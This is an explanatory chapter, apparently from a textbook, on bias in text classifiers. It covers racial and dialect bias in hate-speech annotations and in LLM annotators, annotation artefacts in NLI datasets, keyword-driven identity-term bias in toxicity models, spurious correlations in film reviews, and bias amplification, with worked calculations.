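In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for racial bias in the labels used to train hate speech classifiers. They used two collections of tweets. In the first, of about 25,000 tweets, at least three crowd workers had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the second, of about 100,000, five workers had labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. An existing program, trained on 60 million located tweets and US census data,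 estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English.

This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one. Its correlations with the labels for hatred were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. The crowd workers apparently associated the dialect more with rudeness than with hate.

A correlation doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from an online list of hate speech, which may pick up a different mix of tweets from each dialect. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that testing this would require deep knowledge of each community's norms.

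They then trained a classifier on each collection. For the smaller one, they used the majority label and dropped tweets with tied votes. They compared each classifier's errors on African American English with its errors on the English more typical of white users.

| Result, judged against the human labels | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
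| Larger collection: wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labelled "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Smaller collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The 46.3% understates the problem because it covers only tweets that the crowd workers had not labelled offensive. The classifier's error comes on top of any harshness in the labels. We would expect this kind of exaggeration from the cross-entropy example. When most tweets in a dialect are labelled offensive, the classifier learns to treat the dialect itself as evidence of offensiveness.

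The classifier's accuracy, however, was higher on the dialect tweets, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for speakers of the dialect. Presumably it scored well because so many of the dialect tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", and a classifier that flags nearly everything gets those right. The larger collection's classifier also made the opposite error, letting through far more of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had objected to or marked as spam.

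The pattern also appeared in tweets outside the training data. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. In another collection, 4,132 people had stated their own race, so the comparison didn't depend on a program's guess about dialect. The averages there were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five datasets of abusive tweets.

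If annotators misjudge the dialect because they don't recognise it, telling them about it should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets with three separate groups of crowd workers, collecting five answers per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw a note naming the dialect a program had detected, and the third saw the tweet with a note on the author's likely race.

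| Share of answers calling a tweet in African American English offensive | No note | Dialect named | Likely race named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%.

The notes came with instructions that certain words are harmless in African American English, and the instructions on race included worked examples, so some workers may simply have done as the instructions suggested. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues point out that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected their answers. The sample also included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful, and the averages don't separate these from the harmless ones, so part of the drop might come from workers excusing real abuse.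 Still, all three groups read the same tweets, and up to 12 in every 100 answers moved out of the "offensive" category. A label evidently depends on what annotators know about the author as well as on the text.

### Which annotators disagree, and about what

Two years later, several of the same researchers studied how ratings vary with the people who give them. For the first experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist attitudes.

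| Correlation between a belief and rating posts as racist | Posts prejudiced against Black people | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | not significant |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |

People with more racist beliefs were much less likely to see racism in the prejudiced posts. About a third of the variation in ratings of those posts was associated with raters' beliefs (the squared correlation), compared with less than 1% for the dialect posts.

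Race made less difference than the researchers expected. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of the dialect posts did not differ significantly. A company that recruits more Black annotators could therefore still get much the same labels for dialect posts. But the study used only five dialect posts, and none contained the swearwords or reclaimed slurs that cause many of the labelling problems.

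The second experiment had 173 participants and covered 571 posts, some of which did contain such words. Conservatives and people with more traditional values rated the dialect posts as somewhat more offensive, but the differences were again modest.

Knowing the dialect may matter more than race. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American English. Three of the annotators were Black and fluent in the dialect, and nine didn't speak it. The fluent annotators generally found more emotion in the tweets, but the other nine saw disgust more often in the dialect tweets. The labels of those nine also depended more on profanity. Three people are too few to represent a community, and since all three were both Black and fluent, the comparison can't separate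 the effects of race and fluency.

A classifier's scores can agree more with some annotators than with others. In a pilot study, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their participants' ratings. For the prejudiced posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with ratings from people low in them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the dialect posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who believe there is one correct way to use English.

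### Keeping every annotator's label

Keeping every annotator's answer preserves a record of who disagreed, which a majority vote hides. Sap and colleagues say the usual practice of reducing toxicity ratings to a majority label is inadequate. They suggest modelling how ratings vary between individual annotators or between groups with different identities and beliefs.

The simplest version trains the classifier on shares. A post that three out of five annotators found offensive gets the target 0.6 instead of 1, and the classifier no longer treats it like a unanimous case. A fuller version predicts each annotator's answer separately:

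$$P(\text{annotator } a \text{ says "offensive"}) = \sigma\big(w_a \cdot h(x) + b_a\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is a list of numbers that summarises the text $x$ and is the same for every annotator, $w_a$ and $b_a$ are weights fitted to annotator $a$ alone, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose that three annotators take a greeting for an insult and two, who know the dialect, do not. The majority label is "offensive". The model with separate weights for each annotator can predict that people who know the dialect would find the next such greeting harmless, and a platform could decide to follow their judgement.

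Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023), in *Data Bias Management*, would let the people who use the results decide how to adjust for annotators' bias. They cite evidence that American annotators give higher truthfulness ratings to politicians of their own party, and argue that a researcher who "corrects" such labels only substitutes another preference. They propose recording who labelled each item and what their background is, and then showing users the bias. This suits a search engine, where each user can choose a different setting, better than it suits moderation, where a post stays up or comes down for everybody.

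Data are also scarce. Demartini and colleagues note that a few people usually contribute most of the labels in paid online work. The other annotators may label too few texts for researchers to fit weights for them. Researchers could instead pool annotators by identity or belief, but the correlations for the dialect posts suggest that such groups would predict very little for those posts, where the majority label is most suspect.

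A more basic objection to modelling each annotator is that some disagreement is plain error. Suppose five annotators hold the same view of a set of clear posts, and each clicks on the wrong answer 10% of the time. All five will be right on 0.9⁵ = 59% of the posts, so at least one person will seem to dissent on the other 41%. Modelling each annotator would waste effort on slips that a vote removes. Vague rules also produce disagreement that has little to do with anyone's perspective, which is probably why agreement rose when Nakamura and colleagues made a codebook more precise.

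Researchers can separate some of these cases by having people label the same texts twice. Annotators are unlikely to repeat a slip but will usually repeat an opinion. An annotator who doesn't know that a phrase is friendly will also misread it every time, and a model that reproduces that annotator's labels will preserve the misreading as though it were an opinion. Researchers can also explain the phrase and ask again, as the 2019 experiment suggests. An annotator who then changes their answer was probably mistaken, although some people will change it only to please the researcher.

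The case for keeping individual labels is strongest when annotators have stable reasons for disagreeing that an explanation doesn't change, as many probably do about free speech. Voting is better when they disagree through carelessness. If most of them misunderstand the text, the remedy is to find annotators who understand it.

### Dialect bias in current language models

Developers often use people's rankings of answers to train a reward model, a program that scores possible answers while they tune a language model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English, and often scored such texts below equivalents in mainstream white English. Annotators' judgements can therefore reach a language model used to label text even if nobody asked the annotators about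 dialect, and the model has no single labelled dataset that somebody could repair.

The broadest recent test, Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), covers 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in a standard version and a version in African American English with the same content. The models labelled each message as toxic or not and as angry or not. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the dialect versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points on average, and the gap was statistically significant for nine of them.

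Models tend to share their errors, so eighteen models leaning the same way are much weaker evidence than eighteen independent tests. Twenty messages is also a small sample, and adding listed grammatical features to a standard sentence may not produce what a speaker of the dialect would write. But the matched design rules out the main objection to the 2019 correlations, that the dialect tweets might really have been ruder.

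Tests on real tweets found bias in the same direction. Dorn and colleagues used their fluent annotators' labels as the reference for dialect tweets, so a model could not score better by copying outsiders' misreadings. SpanEmo, a popular trained emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-based models also falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used trained classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as those it gave standard text.

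Naming the dialect, the remedy that worked on people in 2019, is less dependable with models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and aggression. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard version written by a crowd worker. The models gave the dialect versions worse ratings, and naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap. The comparison with people is loose, because the 2019 crowd workers judged offensiveness and were also told how the dialect uses certain words. Without that explanation, the label might just as easily bring a stereotype to mind in people.

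The bias was also larger when a model was given both versions together than when it rated them separately, though not consistently for other models in the Llama family. Törnberg's models received ten messages at a time in a random mix of dialects, so the gaps might be smaller for a model that labels one post at a time. Researchers who put many texts into one prompt to save money may be making the bias worse.

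Explaining the dialect gives mixed results. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that the people they target have partly reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. Agreement between the systems and the community's majority label, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On the slur against Black people, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

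These figures probably exaggerate how badly the systems misread the posts. The community's annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to their group, whereas the models' basic prompt only defined the task. Some systems were also designed for a different purpose. WildGuard, for example, which checks requests to chatbots for harm, flagged every reclaimed use, and Chance and Chang counted its warnings as judgements that a slur was derogatory.

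When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service came closer to the community's labels, but Llama 3 and a model called WildChat moved further away. Google's ShieldGemma outputs a probability that a post breaks the rules. Telling it that reclaimed language is allowed lowered this probability by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, the instruction seems to have had some of the intended effect while also letting more abuse through. Chance and Chang instead describe the change as a general softening that doesn't help the system tell the two uses apart.

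Since 2019, developers have made more progress on open prejudice than on dialect. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports a *Nature* finding that as language models became less overtly racist, they became more covertly racist in their judgements of dialect. Törnberg found a similar split in 2026. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names, but rated the same self-introduction an average of 30 points less employable when it was in African American English. Developers can easily check for bias by swapping names, but may not think to check dialects as well.

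It is harder to say whether the bias against the dialect has shrunk. The 2019 classifier wrongly flagged 46% of dialect tweets and 9% of others, a gap of 37 points, while the gap for the models of early 2026 was 9 points. But the first comparison uses real tweets and human labels, and the second uses 20 invented messages, all confrontational. None of these tests covers general-purpose language models released since the spring of 2026.

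## Misleading patterns in the training texts

A classifier can learn a bias even when every label in its training data is correct. Suppose a shop trains one on 1,000 complaints and 1,000 compliments, and most of the complaints come from Leeds, where the depot flooded that winter. The word "Leeds" then helps predict the label "negative", so the classifier learns to give it a negative weight. As a result, it scores a compliment that mentions Leeds lower than an equally positive one that mentions Bristol.

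The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Developers normally set aside part of a dataset before training and test the classifier on that part. Most of the complaints in it also come from Leeds, so the misleading pattern raises the test score.

Some of these patterns come from people who write texts for a dataset, and others come from the choice of which existing texts to collect.

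### Sentences written to order

An annotation artefact is a pattern left in a dataset by the way it was written or labelled, which makes it possible to predict the label without the intended reasoning. The clearest examples come from natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction), given that the premise is true. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

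For SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis of each kind, so nearly every label was correct from the start. A label should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone, because the same sentence can be true of one photograph and false of another.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to label each item from the hypothesis alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53% against a baseline of 35%.

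To find the words that gave the labels away, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction divides how often the word and the label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero for an uninformative word and positive for one that occurs with the label more often than chance would predict. Suppose "nobody" occurs in 300 hypotheses, of which 290 are contradictions, and a third of the dataset is contradictions. The fraction is (290/300) / (1/3) = 2.9, and its natural logarithm is 1.06. A word that occurred only three times, always in contradictions, would score slightly higher, probably by luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts, which would reduce the rare word's fraction from 3 to about 1.02 but that of "nobody"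 only from 2.9 to 1.95.

Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction, presumably because negating a caption is the quickest way to contradict it. "Sleeping" was another, since it rules out almost any activity, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to add a purpose or other details that the caption didn't mention, with words like "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Entailments were often shorter and vaguer, with "animal" in place of "dog" and "outdoors" in place of "beach".

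The instructions given to the workers probably caused some of these patterns. The guidelines included the sentences about the two dogs, which contain "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick". Every worker was shown this example, and it seems to have influenced hundreds of thousands of sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues then examined how heavily more sophisticated models relied on the same clues. They called a test item easy if the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and hard otherwise. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, read both sentences. It scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

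DIIN must have used more than giveaway words, because a model that relied on them alone would have got most of the hard items wrong. But its overall score overstated how well it could compare two sentences. Some of the hard items may be difficult for other reasons, such as odd phrasing, so the artefacts may not explain the whole 21-point gap.

A stricter test gives a similar result. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for phrases that usually appeared with one label. For example, 85.2% of SNLI hypotheses that mentioned "video games" were contradictions. They selected the test items in which every such phrase pointed to the wrong label. One hypothesis described a bare-chested man as having "no chest hair", which was true, although "no" usually signalled a contradiction. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 98.9% when the phrases pointed to the right label and 75.8%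 when they pointed to the wrong one.

Artefacts are common but not universal. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the baseline on six, including SNLI, where the gain was 35 percentage points. It did no better than the baseline on three of the five datasets in which people had judged ready-made pairs. Having people write hypotheses to order therefore seems to be a major cause of artefacts, but it can't be the only one, since the classifier gained 21 points on a dataset that a program had generated from templates.

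### Deleting or reweighting the easy items

Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the easy items and training on the rest can fail as a remedy. Suppose "no" occurs in 80 contradictions, 10 neutral hypotheses and 10 entailments. If the 80 are deleted, "no" never occurs in a contradiction, so a classifier trained on the remaining items would wrongly learn that "no" rules out contradiction. The easy items also contain useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

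*HypoNLI* describes a more careful version, which deletes every training item that contains a giveaway phrase, whatever its label. This avoids reversing the pattern, but one model lost 56% of its training data, and its overall accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Its accuracy on the hard items rose only from 58.9% to 61.5%.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, kept every item and changed how much each one counted. They gave an item with hypothesis $h$ and label $y$ the weight

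$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}$$

where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the correct label as estimated from the hypothesis alone. In the example with "no", each of the 80 contradictions would get a weight of 1.25 and each of the other 20 items a weight of 10. Each label then has a total weight of 100, and "no" predicts nothing.

They tested the method on DIIN, with a small adjustment to keep the weights from becoming extreme. When they trained it on MultiNLI and tested it on JOCI, a dataset in which MultiNLI's artefacts are misleading, reweighting raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 48.6%. On MultiNLI itself, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 66.7%, and some fall is expected because those test items contain the artefacts too. But accuracy also fell on MultiNLI's hard items, from 66.2% to 62.2%, so the model seems to have lost some real ability as well as relying less on the artefacts. On SNLI, a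 similar setting slightly improved accuracy on the hard items.

### The habits of particular writers

A few people often write most of a dataset, and each has their own writing habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets with records of who wrote each item. One was OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 multiple-choice science questions written by 84 crowd workers, the most prolific of whom wrote 24%.

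They first checked whether BERT could recognize the writers. It identified the busiest OpenBookQA writer with an F1 of 0.8, and did about as well or better on the five busiest writers of CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They then tested BERT on questions by groups of five writers whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size for all five groups they tried. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

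Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers had simply written harder questions. They took one prolific writer at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, in both question-answering datasets. The questions were therefore not especially hard, and BERT had needed to learn the writer's style. The same change made little difference on MultiNLI, which is much larger and had 380 writers. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items.

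### Datasets written by language models

A dataset written by one language model has, in effect, a single writer. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B rewrite about a third of SNLI, with nearly the same instructions the crowd workers had received. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the models' datasets, compared with 72% on the matching part of the human-written dataset.

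Bad labels can't explain why GPT-4's dataset had much stronger artefacts than the original, because its labels were slightly better. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the original ones.

The models' texts were highly repetitive. Proebsting and Poliak report that roughly a third of the sentences GPT-4 wrote to contradict a caption mention swimming, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated. A classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on every model's dataset but barely beat the baseline on the human-written one.

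The human and machine artefacts also overlapped. BERT trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on the human ones. The shared instructions may be partly responsible, since their example of an entailment begins with "There", which became a giveaway in both GPT-4's and Mistral's hypotheses.

These models date from 2023, and nobody filtered their output. A newer model with a prompt that asks for variety would probably repeat itself less. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who trains a sentiment classifier on reviews invented by a language model. If most of the negative reviews are about late parcels, the classifier may learn to recognize late parcels and miss other complaints.

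A language model that only labels existing texts can't add artefacts to their wording. But it can still have fixed labelling habits, as a single annotator can, and a classifier trained on its labels would copy those habits.

### Which texts get collected

Most classifiers of sentiment or hate speech train on texts that people wrote for their own purposes, so the main risk of misleading patterns comes from how researchers choose the texts. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. At 1%, researchers would have to label about 100,000 random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones.

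People who collect posts to train abuse classifiers usually search for keywords. A search for insults often aimed at Muslims will find many abusive posts that contain the word "Muslim" and miss ordinary posts about cooking for Ramadan. The classifier then sees the word mostly in abuse and learns to treat it as a sign of abuse. Annotators add to the problem when they mislabel harmless posts in a dialect they don't know, but the skew would exist even if they made no mistakes.

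The same skew can arise without a keyword search if people mostly use a word as an insult. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe the best-known case, a classifier of toxic comments, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They trained it at Jigsaw, a Google company, on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions gave very high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

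The cause was the company that the word kept. It appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall, which gives a PMI of log 6, or about 1.8. In the test portion, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments with the word that were toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

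| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded. If a classifier's only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", "toxic" would be the best guess. That guess becomes a bias when the word still determines the score even though the rest of the comment is plainly friendly. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

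Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the classifier without changing any labels. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring the share of toxic texts among texts containing each word into line with the rest of the data. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages instead.

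They tested the versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group, and measured how far the error rate for each identity term differed from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|$$

Here FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the same share for sentences with the term $t$. The added passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random passages slightly increased it. The repair hardly changed the classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones, but it left most of the inequality in place.

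Tests on artificial sentences may even understate the bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), a later analysis of versions of the same kind of classifier, reports more bias on real comments than on artificial ones. Again, the bias was mostly toxicity scores that were too high for harmless comments about identity. The repair had worked best on short comments, where the bias had been strongest.

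Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's moderation service still had this fault in 2024. A language model that labels from instructions hasn't been trained on the texts a particular team collected by keyword search, but it may have learned similar associations elsewhere.

### Five collections of tweets

Davidson and colleagues compared five datasets of abusive tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues had studied. They trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in each dataset, then applied each classifier to tweets from people whose language a program had linked to Black or white Americans.

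| Source of the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets with this label | White-aligned tweets with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 17 terms, labelled by researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Same search, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Search for terms from a public list of hate speech | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Search for ten words and phrases | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
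| Random tweets, plus some with terms from the list | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

These rates measure how often the classifiers gave each label. Error rates could not be calculated because nobody had labelled the test tweets, so some of the difference between the groups could be real. To reduce this possibility, Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the first classifier labelled 96.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 94.4% of the white-aligned ones as sexist. The ratio between the groups fell from 1.7 to almost 1, but only because the classifier flagged nearly every tweet with the word.

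Most of the other gaps also narrowed in these comparisons, so a few words probably explain much of the original difference. The insult was more than three times as common in Black-aligned tweets. But some differences remained, and one grew. Among tweets containing the insult, the classifier trained partly on random tweets labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

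The activists were supposed to be experts, yet the classifier trained on their labels still found sexism almost twice as often in Black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may have much the same biases as other annotators. But the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search as the researchers, and that choice of tweets could have produced a similar gap whoever labelled them, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

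A narrow search for training examples can also make a classifier miss much of what it is meant to detect. Most of the racist tweets in the first collection were anti-Muslim, and most of the sexist ones were about an Australian television show. The classifier trained on this collection labeled only 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones as racist. Its training data included very few examples of anti-Black racism, so these low figures are weak evidence of how common racism was.

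### Directors and genres in film reviews

Film reviews contain the same fault in a milder form. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a simple sentiment classifier gives large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "animated" and "spielberg". The name of Steven Seagal, a martial-arts film actor, counts against a film more than the word "failure" does.

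Even a choice between neutral words can affect a classifier's output. In the data for *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. The classifier gave "good" a weight of +0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, and it labelled "Really good movie" negative.

Larger models can form similar associations. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examines which words a trained RoBERTa model represents as similar. The model represented "Spielberg" as close to words of real praise, and a model trained on abusive language represented "gay" and "black" as close to offensive words.

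If people generally like Spielberg's films, a classifier that takes account of his name will be right more often, which is useful when the aim is to guess a rating from incomplete information. But a sentiment label is meant to describe what the reviewer wrote, so a complaint about a Spielberg film should be labelled negative. Giving weight to the name also distorts comparisons between directors or genres, because part of any difference in the labels will come from the training data.

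In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton devised a way to test for such shortcuts. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. A worker might turn "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. The genre, plot and actors stayed the same, so a classifier that relies on the genre will keep its original label when it should reverse it.

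| Training reviews | Support vector machine: original reviews | Support vector machine: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 1,707 originals and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The support vector machine did no better than chance on the edited reviews. Its strongest predictors of a positive review included "romantic", and those of a negative review included "horror". Training it on more than ten times as many original reviews helped only a little, because they contained the same associations. Training on both the original and edited versions helped far more. Every horror film then appeared once with a positive review and once with a negative one, so the genre no longer predicted whether a review was positive.

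BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because it had already learned from a large collection of other texts in which these associations didn't hold. Current language models have learned from far more text than BERT, so a film's genre probably misleads them less often, though these tests are too old to show how much less.

Edited reviews might also have been hard for a different reason, such as awkward writing. BERT could tell them from originals 77% of the time, so their style differed. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, checked this with reviews that researchers had edited. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People who had not edited the reviews scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. They found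 the two about equally easy, although they were researchers on the project.

Paired training also helped beyond film reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on Amazon product reviews, it scored 85.1% after training on both versions and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. Results were similar for most of their other models, and for tweets and reviews of local businesses. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, which is affordable for a few thousand reviews. But the method works only if the workers don't change the misleading words. Gardner and colleagues also warn that passing a test built from such edits can't prove that a model uses no shortcuts.

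### When a classifier exaggerates a skew

A classifier can turn a modest skew in its training data into a larger one in its labels. Suppose 60% of horror reviews and 40% of romance reviews are negative. In both genres, 70% of reviews are worded so plainly that the classifier always labels them correctly. The other 30% are unclear, and the only useful clue is the genre. The classifier's best guess for an unclear horror review is "negative", so it labels all of the unclear horror reviews negative.

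| 1,000 horror reviews | Really negative | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| 700 clear reviews | 420 | 420 |
| 300 unclear reviews | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 720 |

The classifier reports that 72% of horror reviews are negative and, by the same reasoning, that 28% of romance reviews are. A real gap of 20 points has become one of 44. If $s$ is the real share of negative reviews in a genre, $s$ is above one half, and $c$ is the share of reviews that are clear, then the share labelled negative is

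$$s' = cs + (1 - c)$$

There is no exaggeration when every review is clear ($c = 1$). If no review contains a useful clue, the classifier labels every review negative in a genre where 51% are negative. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a version of this result in which even the best possible classifier nearly always predicts the same label, although the two labels are almost equally common.

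Accuracy gives developers no reason to avoid the effect. The classifier in the example labels 88% of reviews correctly. If it ignored genre and guessed at random on the unclear reviews, it would label only 85% correctly and would report a gap of 14 points, which is too small.

The example also suggests that exaggeration is likely when the group is easy to recognize and the correct label is not. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion from controlled experiments on machine-learning models in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They also found that the strength of the effect varied with the model's accuracy, size and overconfidence, with the amount of training data, and over the course of training. Exaggeration is therefore likely in sentiment analysis of sarcastic film reviews, because a few words usually reveal a film's genre but not the reviewer's sarcasm.

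Training can add to the problem because it reduces the average error, and most of that average comes from the largest group. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that, under certain conditions, a model tends to learn the majority's patterns first and needs more training to learn a minority's. They illustrate this with images and tabular data, so it is an open question how strongly it affects text classifiers.

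Part of the exaggeration comes from forcing every review into one category. If the classifier instead gave each unclear horror review a 0.6 probability of being negative, those 300 reviews would add 180 to the negative total, giving the correct estimate of 600 out of 1,000. Anyone who needs only the overall share can therefore average the probabilities instead of counting labels.

Averaging the probabilities works only while new reviews have the same skew as the training data. Suppose horror films improve and half of the new reviews are negative. Averaging gives an estimate of 53% negative, because the classifier still assigns unclear horror reviews a 60% probability of being negative. Counting the labels gives 65%.

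## Gender, race and nationality in sentiment scores

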